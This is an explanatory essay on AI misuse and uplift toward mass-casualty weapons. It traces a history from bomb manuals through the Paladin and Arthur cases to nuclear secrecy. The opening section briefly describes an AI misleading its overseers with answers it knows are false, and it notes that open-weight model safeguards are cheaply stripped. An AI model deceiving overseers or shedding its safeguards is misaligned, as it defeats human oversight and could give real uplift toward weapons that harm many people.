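# How AI misuse is framed, from published instructions to mass-casualty weapons

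## Misuse, uplift and the steps between information and harm

AI misuse is the use of an AI model to cause harm on purpose. It includes ordinary crimes such as fraud, but the people who write company safety policies and AI laws have concentrated on the rarer case in which a model helps someone who wants to kill or injure many people. Since the nineteenth century, people have argued over whether published instructions for violence make violence more likely. The debate began with bomb manuals, then extended to nuclear secrets and hazardous biology papers, and most recently to AI models.

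Lockpicking is a harmless example with most of the same parts. Suppose someone who has never picked a lock wants to open her own padlock without its key. She can learn from a manual how the lock works and which tools people use, but the manual is the same for every reader. She can describe her lock on a hobbyists' forum, and someone who has opened a similar one may reply, though the answer may be slow or wrong. A patient tutor answers at once, sees which mistake she is making and stays until the lock opens. All three may draw on the same published facts, but they differ in how much of the work of finding, sorting and applying those facts is left to her. A language model gives help somewhere between the forum's and the tutor's, and much of the disagreement about AI misuse is about how close it comes to the tutor's.

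### Misuse, accident and misalignment

A model can also do damage that no user wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. A mistake involves no adversary; for example, a system running a power grid overloads a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. In misalignment, the system itself acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving its human overseers convincing answers that it has the information to recognise as false. The paper also describes structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

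A lockpicking tutor may teach a burglar, give bad advice that ruins the lock, or plan to rob the house himself. Shah and colleagues distinguish the AI equivalents, misuse, mistakes and misalignment, because they need different remedies. They acknowledge that these areas overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it. Their definition of misuse is narrower than the everyday meaning because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. It therefore excludes a government that builds a model to attack others, though most people would call that misuse.

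Making a model more obedient does not prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a system that faithfully pursues its user's goals will pursue bad ones too, and they argue that many current techniques for making systems follow human wishes plausibly raise the risk of misuse. They are writing about hypothetical AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, but the same reasoning applies to less capable systems. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise classes weapons misuse as a harm that comes from a model's competence rather than its failure.

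### Who controls a model after release

A large language model is a computer program that produces text from patterns it has learned in very large amounts of existing text, rather than from rules written by developers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until its output fits the training material well. Developers then refine the model's behaviour in a second stage, when they can train it to refuse certain requests. The finished program has no separate collection of dangerous documents that someone could remove. Researchers have tried to delete particular abilities after training, but Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technique remained elusive and might also damage useful abilities.

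The weights of a hosted model stay on computers controlled by the developer or a company it works with, and users send requests through a website, app or programming interface. The developer can filter those requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and correct a flaw for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that such a release is irreversible. Websites can take the weights down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests, and the developer doesn't see what they then ask it.

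A company that hosts a model can record who uses it and supervise that use, but it loses this control when people download an open-weight model and run their own copies. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, reports that her team found removing the safeguards from several capable open-weight models trivial and cheap. She also calls these models a central part of the AI ecosystem, and they have considerable benefits. Researchers can inspect them, small organisations can adapt them to neglected languages, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to anyone else. Hosting doesn't guarantee permanent control either, because thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

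### From intention to harm

Knowledge is only one part of a weapons plot, just as being able to pick a lock is only one part of a burglary. The plotter also needs a motive and materials, and must produce the weapon, deliver it and avoid detection. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, divides the process more finely. Its steps for chemical and biological plots run from choosing a weapon and target, through acquiring resources, production, weaponisation (preparing the material for use in a device) and deployment, to self-protection and evading defences. Its nuclear scenario replaces production with transport and a border crossing.

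The study does not score motive. Each participant receives a fictional attacker with a life history and a grievance, so the motive is there from the start. That is a sensible way to measure skill, but outside a study, motive may be the scarcest ingredient. American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to the Transformer article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Investigators concluded that the sender had both the expertise and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. This record is reassuring about trained biologists, but it is much less informative about how many people have the motive and lack only the skill, and those are the people a tutor would help.

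Later steps can fail too. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. The cult had motive, money and a working chemical weapon. But its members had not worked out where and how to release it, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer, and the toll was far lower than it might have been. Guerra describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

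How much comfort to take from this depends on how many of the steps a model can help with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot has six independent steps and the plotter has an even chance at each. His chance of completing all six is 1 in 64. Perfect knowledge would make one step certain and raise his chance to 1 in 32, which is double but still unlikely. Now suppose instead that a helper raises his chance from 50 to 70 per cent at four of the six steps and does nothing for the other two. His overall chance becomes 0.7⁴ × 0.5², or about 1 in 17, nearly four times the original, although no single step has become easy. Real steps are not independent, plotters can try again, and nobody knows the true figures. But two careful people can agree that information is only one step and still disagree about AI, because one is thinking of a better manual and the other of a tutor who also helps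 with planning and with whatever goes wrong.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the usual term for the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from having an AI model. It is measured against a baseline, the tools the person is assumed to have without the model, so it has no meaning until somebody states that baseline. To learn what a tutor adds, one would compare pupils who have a tutor, a manual and a forum with pupils who have only the manual and the forum. A comparison with pupils who have nothing would credit the tutor with everything the pupils could have read for themselves. Policymakers make the same kind of comparison for the release of a whole model and call the difference marginal risk.

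Gupta and colleagues give their control group the internet through a traditional search engine. Non-experts in the biological part must have completed at least one relevant college-level course but not a degree in the field. Both limits affect the result, because a complete beginner may be unable to use good advice and a specialist may not need it. The researchers test separately whether a model helps participants write a plan from nothing and whether it helps them improve a plan they already have. Specialists grade the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which participants had access to the model. These grades apply only to the written plan. Someone who can describe perfectly how to pick a lock may still fail to pick one, because part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice rather than instructions.

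Early sceptics held that a chatbot could tell a malicious person nothing that he could not find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, answers that it makes a stark difference whether a person gets "all the information synthesized" or has to hunt for the pieces and probably fail. Both claims can be true, since facts can be public and still take work to gather and use. The baseline of "internet access without AI" is also changing, because search engines have begun to put AI-written summaries above their results and fewer and fewer people search without AI.

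### Dual-use knowledge and CBRN weapons

Locksmiths, locked-out tenants and burglars can all use a lesson in opening locks. Knowledge or technology that is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual-use. Biology is the standard example, because much of what helps a researcher understand a disease could also help somebody spread one. Chin therefore treats a model's biological ability as a hazard in the engineer's sense, a potential source of harm that may never cause any. A developer who removed that ability would also take it away from medical researchers. Guerra favours managed access over prohibition, which means defining who the legitimate users are and making sure they get the most powerful tools.

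CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons injure through the toxic action of a substance on the body. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins derived from them, to cause disease or death. Radiological weapons expose people to radiation or contaminate a place with it, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion. The four are grouped together because each could cause mass-casualty harm, meaning death or serious injury to many people in one event. There is no agreed number of casualties for this. Gupta and colleagues set the minimum at 100, while Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophic risk. Cyberattacks are usually put in a separate category because the steps from information to harm are different. An attack that takes place entirely on computers needs no physical weapon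 material, and an AI system could in principle carry it out with no person involved.

### Novices and experts

Uplift to novices spreads an existing ability to more people, while uplift to experts can make possible what no one could do before. A tutor who trains a beginner to the level of an ordinary locksmith adds one more person who can commit familiar kinds of burglary, whereas a master locksmith with a new instrument might open a lock that had defeated the whole trade. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned both of malicious but otherwise average people who could rent intelligence and of experts who could cause destruction on a larger scale than before. An intermediate possibility is that experts will do familiar things faster.

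According to Bengio and colleagues, which group gains more is still debated. Trials on novices cannot settle it, and Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill. The two concerns also involve different software. Language models help people who know little by explaining and troubleshooting, while biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins, have mostly served people who already know a lot. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of one such tool, AlphaFold, and was soon confused by the results.

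That separation is weakening because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can now operate specialised tools and explain the output in plain language. As for the ceiling, Chin knew of no credible claim as of September 2025 that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. By then, researchers had used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. This is early evidence about design, but it does not show whether a malicious expert could complete the remaining steps.

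### Questions that each period answered differently

Disputes over dangerous information, whether on paper or in a model, return to a few questions that people have answered differently in different periods. One is who the feared actor is. A lone amateur, a trained scientist with a grievance, an organised group and a state lack different things, and Guerra thinks safeguards on a model might stop the amateur but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. Another is what that actor could already find, which depends on the libraries, search engines and older models of the day. A third is how large the harm could be, since a restriction that would be absurd for a book on lock picking may be reasonable where thousands of lives are at stake.

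A publisher can turn down a manuscript, and the developer of a hosted model can refuse a request, but neither can recall a book or a set of model weights once other people have copies. Guerra's list of measures against biological attacks extends well beyond controlling information. It includes companies that screen orders for genetic material, monitoring that detects misuse early, and governments that can respond quickly and trace an attack to its source.

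## Bomb manuals in print and online, 1885 to 2025

### Three manuals and where their contents came from

In 1885 Johann Most, a German anarchist living in New York, published *Revolutionäre Kriegswissenschaft* ("The Science of Revolutionary Warfare"), a handbook that covered making and using explosives. A year later, prosecutors used it as evidence in a murder trial. On 4 May 1886 somebody had thrown a bomb at police who were breaking up a labour rally near Haymarket Square in Chicago. Seven officers and several civilians died from the explosion and the shooting that followed. Prosecutors never identified the bomb-thrower, but they charged eight anarchists with murder on the theory that the men had conspired to bring about such an attack. They read passages of Most's book to the jury in translation. The jury convicted all eight, and the state hanged four of them. Governor John Altgeld pardoned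 the three surviving prisoners in 1893 because he thought the trial had been unfair.

The prosecutors did not know who had thrown the bomb, so they could not show that the book had taught him anything. They used it instead as evidence of the defendants' intent, because some of the defendants ran newspapers that had promoted it. A century later, American prosecutors were still using manuals as evidence of intent, even when they could not show that a manual had helped anyone.

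Johann Most had worked in an explosives factory, but much of his text came from military and technical literature that was already on sale. Historians usually attribute *La Salute è in voi* ("Health Is Within You"), an Italian pamphlet from about 1905, to Ettore Molinari, a chemist who was better qualified than Most and also wrote textbooks on industrial chemistry. Luigi Galleani, an anarchist who published a newspaper in Vermont, sold the pamphlet to his readers but had to warn them of an error in one of its formulas. American investigators later blamed his followers for a series of bombings in 1919.

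William Powell was nineteen and angry about the Vietnam War when he began *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which came out in 1971 and became the most famous book of its kind. He did most of his research in the New York Public Library, where he copied from military manuals and other open publications. Powell later became a Christian and a schoolteacher and asked his publisher to stop printing the book, but the publisher owned the copyright and kept selling it. He repeated the request in the *Guardian* in 2013, but by then digital copies and imitations had been circulating for about two decades.

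These authors discovered little. They collected scattered technical material, picked out what a bomber might want and rewrote it for people without training. That saved their readers some work, but anyone willing to spend enough time in a good library could have done the same, as Powell had.

### Oklahoma City and the worry about the internet

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal office building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Within hours somebody had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a legal briefing for members of Congress. Politicians worried that the instructions would help imitators, both terrorists, including hate groups, and teenagers fascinated by fireworks. Little of the material online was new, but teenagers no longer had to order a book by post or ask a librarian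 for it.

In June 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute information about making explosives if the distributor intended or knew that it would be used to further a crime. The Senate approved her proposal by voice vote, although Senator Orrin Hatch had pointed out that legitimate manufacturers teach people to make and use explosives. Legal commentators also doubted that the ban was constitutional. House and Senate negotiators removed it from the final bill, and Senator Joe Biden tried to restore it but lost 51 to 48. Congress instead ordered the attorney general to study how easily people could find such information, whether criminals used it, and how far the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press would allow a ban.

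### The Justice Department's study of 1997

The US Department of Justice (1997) assigned the study to a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). Some of them looked for instructions the way a member of the public might. A "cursory search" of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications substantially devoted to making bombs and other weapons, all of which a visitor could read and copy. The FBI's explosives unit held another 48 underground publications that it could easily have bought from commercial sellers. One committee member found more than 110 texts on a single website.

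Some of the library books had openly violent titles. Others were manuals for soldiers, miners and road builders, and one was a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland. The committee judged that these contained information just as useful to a bomber as the openly violent books did. A ban on the subject matter would therefore have covered the farming guide too, which makes this a clear example of the dual-use problem.

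The committee also had to decide whether its report would help bombers, since it named titles and printed excerpts. It concluded that the information was already so easy to find that reprinting it would create no additional risk. This is a marginal-risk argument, made long before anyone applied one to AI models. It works well for a single excerpt from a book already on sale, but is less convincing for a list of titles, because a good list saves the reader some of the searching.

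Online discussion groups worked much like the lockpicker's forum. In August 1996 a participant in one group asked for a recipe and got an answer the next day, with a warning that the work was probably too difficult to do in a kitchen. Another complained that he had nearly blown his arms off following an earlier recipe, and someone replied that it was his own fault.

The committee next looked for evidence that criminals had used published instructions. In its clearest example, a bombing suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted copying his design from a *Reader's Digest* article about the murder of Robert Vance, a federal judge. Members of an anti-tax group in Minnesota learned how to make the poison ricin from a mail-order pamphlet, and the FBI arrested them while they were still discussing whom to attack. The FBI also arrested three people in Oklahoma who had followed a manual when they began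 building a bomb intended for the offices of a civil-rights organisation.

In other cases the connection was looser. Investigators found a copy of *The Anarchist Cookbook* at the home of Walter Moody, who murdered Judge Vance, and manuals in the possession of people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The only general count came from the ATF, which reported that between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered bomb-making literature that the suspects had obtained from the internet. In the most recent case, two boys aged 11 and 14 had badly burned themselves while following instructions at a kitchen stove.

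Nuclear threats showed how large the gap between information and capability could be. The department knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Roughly half included sketches, descriptions or phrases taken from public sources, including thrillers. Published material had helped people make threats sound credible, but the department knew of no case in which anyone had used published instructions to build a device that produced a nuclear explosion.

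### Why finding a manual does not show that it mattered

The FBI and ATF expected published instructions to continue to play a significant role in terrorism and violence. An FBI survey found that the frequency of bombings in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but it did not examine whether the spread of instructions contributed to the rise. The committee acknowledged that it had no data on what percentage of the increase, "if any", was due to the instructions.

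The percentage may not have been large. Few American households had internet access by 1994, so online instructions can explain little of the increase. Printed manuals reached more people, but *The Anarchist Cookbook* had already been on sale for thirteen years when the period began. The figures don't rule out that a change in the manuals' circulation contributed.

The ATF's count does not settle the matter either, because it gives the number of cases in which investigators found online literature but not the total number of investigations. The US Department of Justice treated possession of such material as strong circumstantial evidence that a bomber had used it, which is often a reasonable inference. But possession does not show that the bomber needed the material. A person who has decided to build a bomb will look for instructions, so having them may be a result of the decision. Without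 them, he might have found what he needed in a mining manual or, like the man in Topeka, a family magazine.

Researchers cannot measure the uplift from a manual using criminal files, because the files offer no fair comparison. They cover people who acted or came close to acting, but omit people who bought a manual and did nothing and people who gave up because they could not find one. Common estimates put sales of *The Anarchist Cookbook* at more than two million, so almost all of its buyers must have done nothing. Owning a copy would therefore have been very poor evidence that someone was a bomber, even if every bomber in the country had owned one.

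Some plotters in these cases relied on published instructions, as the Topeka suspect said he had, but the cases do not show how many attacks would have failed, or never begun, without them. Congress did not know this when it had to decide whether to pass a law.

### Advocacy, publication and assistance

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) was the obvious obstacle to a ban. In that case, which concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader convicted for a speech at a rally, the Supreme Court ruled that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker is trying to bring about imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to succeed. The Court applied the test strictly four years later, when it overturned the conviction of an anti-war demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later". A bomb manual on sale to the public will almost never meet both conditions,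 because its readers may use it next year or not at all.

Brandenburg's speech was advocacy, though, and a manual is dangerous mainly because it explains how to do something, whatever its author thinks of violence. The US Department of Justice therefore had to consider how far the Constitution protects factual information. It noted that courts rarely allow the government to punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully, particularly when it is available elsewhere. This constitutional reasoning resembles the argument about marginal risk, since punishing one more publisher would achieve little while encyclopaedias and government manuals described explosives.

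Courts treat speech differently when it is part of a crime. A lookout who tells burglars that the police are coming and a bank employee who tells a robber the combination of the safe have only spoken, but neither can use freedom of speech as a defense. The committee added the example of an architecture professor who has the plans of a bank. He may give them to his students, but he becomes an accomplice if he gives them to robbers to help with a robbery that then takes place, even if he copied them from a textbook.

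A person can be convicted of teaching others to commit a crime even if the crime is not imminent. The committee pointed to people convicted of teaching others to cheat on their taxes. Someone who gives that lesson in October can be guilty even though the return is not due until April. This reasoning gave Congress a way around Brandenburg. A law could punish people who gave instructions in order to help with a crime, without restricting the general sale of manuals or the praise of violence.

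Much of that was already illegal. Federal law covered people who conspired to commit a crime, hired someone to commit it or helped someone carry it out. An older offence covered teaching people to use weapons in a riot or other civil disorder. But the general law on accomplices applied only if someone went on to commit the crime, so a teacher could escape liability if the police stopped his pupil in time. It also required the teacher to want the crime to succeed. A bookseller could therefore sell instructions to a customer who said he was planning a murder, as long as the bookseller was indifferent to whether the murder happened.

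### The Hit Man case

Cases about advice to a single pupil or a small class left open what should happen to a publisher who sold instructions to thousands of strangers. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* raised that question. Paladin, a mail-order publisher, sold *Hit Man*, a book on how to carry out a contract killing. James Perry bought a copy and followed some of its advice when he murdered three people in Maryland for money. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for helping him.

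Paladin asked the trial court to dismiss the case on constitutional grounds. For the purposes of that request, it accepted that Perry had followed the book, and that it had sold the book intending and knowing that criminals would use it to plan and commit murder for hire. It had not known of Perry's plans, and its intended audience also included crime writers, police officers and people who merely fantasised about crime. The court ruled for Paladin in 1996. The US Department of Justice argued in its study the following April that the court was wrong, at least insofar as it had thought a publisher's intentions were irrelevant.

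Later in 1997, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (Luttig, 1997), a unanimous appeal court reversed the decision and allowed the relatives to continue their lawsuit. According to a summary by IRIS Merlin, a European legal news service, the court held that freedom of speech does not protect a publisher whose specific purpose is to assist and encourage crime, even if the material is written for a mass audience. Paladin settled the case in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book.

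The decision shows that a publisher can be liable for instructions to the public, but it did not make bomb manuals generally unlawful. Few publishers will admit in writing that they intended to help murderers, so a court would usually have to infer that purpose from other evidence. The Justice Department suggested that this evidence might include statements in the manual, advertising aimed at criminals, or a business that depended on criminal customers. It also expected publishers to reply that they were writing for novelists and the police, which would sometimes be true.

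### The law of 1999

Senators tried twice more to add Feinstein's proposal to defence bills, but negotiators removed it both times. Congress passed a revised version in 1999 as part of a bill for the benefit of the Kerr-McGee Corporation. The provision, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, applies to teaching or distributing information about how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, a category that includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison.

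Section 842(p)(2) contains two offences. Under 842(p)(2)(A), a person is guilty if he distributes the information intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, even if he does not know who that will be. Under 842(p)(2)(B), he is guilty if he gives the information to someone he knows intends to use it for such a crime, even if he does not want the crime to happen. The second offence therefore covers indifferent booksellers, whom the law previously did not reach.

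The Justice Department had recommended this wording after finding a flaw in Feinstein's original, which required knowledge that the information would be used in a crime. Courts generally require a defendant to have been practically certain of a future event, and a seller can hardly ever be certain that a customer will go through with a murder. But a seller can know what the customer intends now, especially if the customer has just told him. The department thought prosecutors could prove that knowledge by showing that the seller was aware of a high probability that the customer had this intent.

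The wording also limits how much the threat of prosecution will discourage lawful speech. Any publisher of a book on explosives can foresee that some unknown reader may misuse it. If that were enough for a conviction, the only safe choice would be to stop selling the book. A seller who must refuse only buyers he knows are planning a crime can keep selling to everyone else.

### United States v. Arthur

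Prosecutors rarely used the new law. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Maryland, Virginia and three neighbouring states, did not have to decide whether the offence based on knowledge was constitutional until more than 25 years later. Christopher Arthur ran a company in North Carolina that sold manuals and training for resisting a "tyrannical government". The FBI began to investigate him in 2020 after a fatal incident involving a customer, Joshua Blessed. Agents found six of Arthur's manuals in Blessed's home, along with fourteen live pipe bombs identical to those the manuals described.

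This is a much closer match than a copy of *The Anarchist Cookbook* on a murderer's shelf. Yet the charge of unlawful teaching concerned a paid lesson that Arthur gave to an FBI informant, not Blessed or the manuals. The informant told Arthur that federal agents had visited his home and he wanted to be ready when they came back. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to defend the house with explosives, and offered to help him design and build one of the arrangements. A jury convicted Arthur on this charge and of eight weapons offences. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the lesson.

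On appeal, Arthur argued that the law covered so much legitimate speech that no court should apply it to anyone, without claiming that the Constitution protected what he himself had told the informant. Judge Agee (2025) rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* in December 2025, with one colleague agreeing and another dissenting. He reasoned that a person who teaches bomb-making to someone he knows is planning an attack has helped with that attack, much as if he had handed over the explosives. He also limited the offence to what the teacher knows at the time, so an author who sends a bomb-making book to ten people has not broken this part of the law if one of them later reveals a violent plan.

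Judge Roger Gregory objected in dissent that the law makes a speaker's guilt depend on what his listener intends. A speaker knows his own purpose but may be unsure of his audience's. Courts sometimes treat a person who ignored suspicious signs as though he had known the truth. Gregory imagined a professor who receives a threatening letter from someone planning to attend a lecture on combustion. A cautious professor might cancel the lecture. The law's broad wording adds to the problem, since it covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part," the manufacture or use of an explosive, and earlier courts had counted petrol as an explosive.

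The judges also disagreed about what instruction contributes to a crime. Agee wrote that the informant could not have committed the crime he described without Arthur's teaching. Gregory cited the Justice Department's 1997 finding that anyone could easily obtain detailed instructions. Gregory has the better evidence on general bomb-making information. But Arthur also asked about the informant's circumstances, adapted the advice to his house and offered further help, which distinguishes a tutor from a manual. The dissent's strongest examples are lectures and books, where the speaker does none of this.

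The majority did not decide how the law treats a manual for the general public. The government suggested that prosecutors use 842(p)(2)(A) for broad distribution, which would require them to prove a criminal purpose, and Agee called this a good point. If later courts agree, an American publisher will remain free to sell a bomb manual as long as it has no criminal purpose and does not knowingly supply a particular criminal. In both *Rice* and *Arthur*, the speaker's state of mind mattered more than how dangerous the information was.

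### Britain's offence of possession

In Britain, reading or keeping a bomb manual can be a crime. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant planned an attack or meant to help with one. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and once the defendant produces some evidence of one, the prosecution must disprove it. Under the 2019 law, journalism and academic research can qualify.

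Read literally, the offence might cover a street map. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, narrowed it to information that is by its nature designed to give practical assistance to a terrorist. This excludes a map that is useful to everyone but still covers a bomb manual. One defendant, a mentally ill prisoner, said he had collected material on explosives only to provoke his guards. The court held that this could not be a reasonable excuse, even if it was true.

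Section 58 lets the police intervene before anyone has built a weapon, and prosecutors don't have to prove what a person meant to do. There is good reason to require that proof, however, because most people who own a manual never use it. Under the British approach, prosecutors and juries have to separate the curious from the dangerous after the police have found the document. In 2017 prosecutors charged Josh Walker, who had fought in Syria with a Kurdish militia against Islamic State, with possessing part of *The Anarchist Cookbook*. He said he had printed it for a role-playing game at his university, and the jury acquitted him.

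## Nuclear and biological information before AI, 1964 to 2018

### The Nth Country Experiment

American courts judged people who sold bomb manuals mainly by what they knew or intended. Congress had already chosen a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, revised in 1954, restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons until the government releases them. Officials read the act as covering facts that a private citizen works out from library books, as well as facts that leak from a laboratory. They considered weapons data "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone produces them.

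Such a rule does little good if the secrets are easy to rediscover. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by early 1964, and President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Officials called the unknown next nuclear power the "Nth country". That spring the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test whether a few able physicists could design a bomb from published sources alone. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has posted the surviving records, though government reviewers blacked out most of the technical parts.

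The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, and Robert Selden joined them the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified material. The committee supervising them communicated with them only in writing, because a surprised expression might have given something away. The participants chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb that the United States had used in 1945, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. Two scientists who reviewed the work said a real government might have cared more about quick results.

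They finished in about three years. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded. Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, saw no evidence that the design was a success. He noted that the reviewers, who had better computer programs, disagreed with some of the young physicists' figures and thought they were too confident about the size of the explosion. The records posted in 2025 include the laboratory's statement that the design succeeded but not the calculations behind it, so outsiders still cannot check the claim.

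Even a complete success would have covered only the paper part of the work. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore hired selectively and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three also assumed that the Nth country could make its own plutonium. The laboratory estimated that the necessary plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, so the design was a very small part of the total cost. Wellerstein adds that the physicists were aiming for an explosion big enough to matter in relations between states. Their work is therefore poor evidence about terrorists, who might settle for a much smaller one.

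The government still considered the design worth protecting. Its reviewers even removed the titles of the public books and articles that the physicists had read, evidently because they thought the list would be too useful to someone designing a nuclear weapon. The Justice Department, by contrast, had printed such titles in its 1997 study of bomb manuals.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine had asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to investigate secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. Morland, who had taken only a few science courses at university, spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing officials, then wrote an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy kept the American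 public out of the debate but did not stop other governments from learning the design. They sent the article to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. The department replied that it contained secret data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed material. He believed that no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. To the question of whether Morland's article was a "do-it yourself" guide, he answered "Probably not", because a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he worried that a medium-sized country with some of these resources might use the article to "by-pass blind alleys" and get its bomb sooner. He gave the example of French physicists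 in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic point about nuclear chain reactions, a mistake that no other physicist noticed for about a year.

Warren was describing uplift to a capable state rather than to an amateur. He argued that the ideas were hard to find because only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American explosion. That small number does not show that missing concepts were holding countries back, since most lacked the industry he had just said was essential and many did not want such a weapon.

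The magazine mainly argued that all of Morland's information was already public. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous when somebody brings them together. Warren largely agreed, and thought that collecting and sorting facts could itself contribute to a weapon. He wrote that an author needs expertise to recognise which facts are relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. He mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren also could not find some of the article's concepts in any public source.

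He then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the disparity of risk, but did not estimate how probable annihilation was. The disparity is a good reason for caution when a harm would be permanent, but a judge who compares only the worst outcomes will nearly always side with the government, however improbable the harm it warns of.

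In *Born Secret*, four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) thought it very improbable. Two of them had given Morland technical comments and all four supported the magazine in court, so they were not neutral. They pointed out that the article had none of the exact measurements a builder would need, and that a country would have to spend billions of dollars to get from Morland's sketch to a weapon. Any country able to do that could find physicists to work out the same ideas. One of the four, George Stanford, still worried that the article would remove some of the hydrogen bomb's mystique and so prompt research that might otherwise never have begun.

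Before the lawsuit, no outsider could tell whether Morland had guessed correctly. The government's public affidavits in the case confirmed that his description was essentially right. DeVolpi and colleagues considered that confirmation a worse breach of security than the article.

The case ended before an appeal court could decide it. The magazine's supporters discovered that the government had declassified a revealing weapons report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a design-your-own-H-bomb contest as a hobby, then wrote his own description of the bomb in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September 1979, and the government dropped the case. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the appeal court lifted Warren's order and *The Progressive* published the article that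 November. The Justice Department announced a year later that it would not prosecute anyone. The order had delayed the article by about six months. No higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own deductions.

### Volokh's three exceptions

Warren's decision left it unclear which other kinds of information a court might suppress. *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 law review article by UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh, proposed a general rule. Volokh starts from strong protection for speech, even when it helps some readers commit murder. He accepts a few more deaths for the sake of free speech, in a country that then had more than 17,000 homicides a year.

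Volokh would let the government restrict speech that substantially helps criminals in only three cases. The first is when the speaker gives information to a few people, knowing they are likely to use it for a crime, which resembles the knowledge offence in section 842(p). The second is when the information has almost no lawful use, such as other people's computer passwords. The third is when the information could help someone cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear attack or a smallpox plague. He is confident about the first exception but tentative about the other two.

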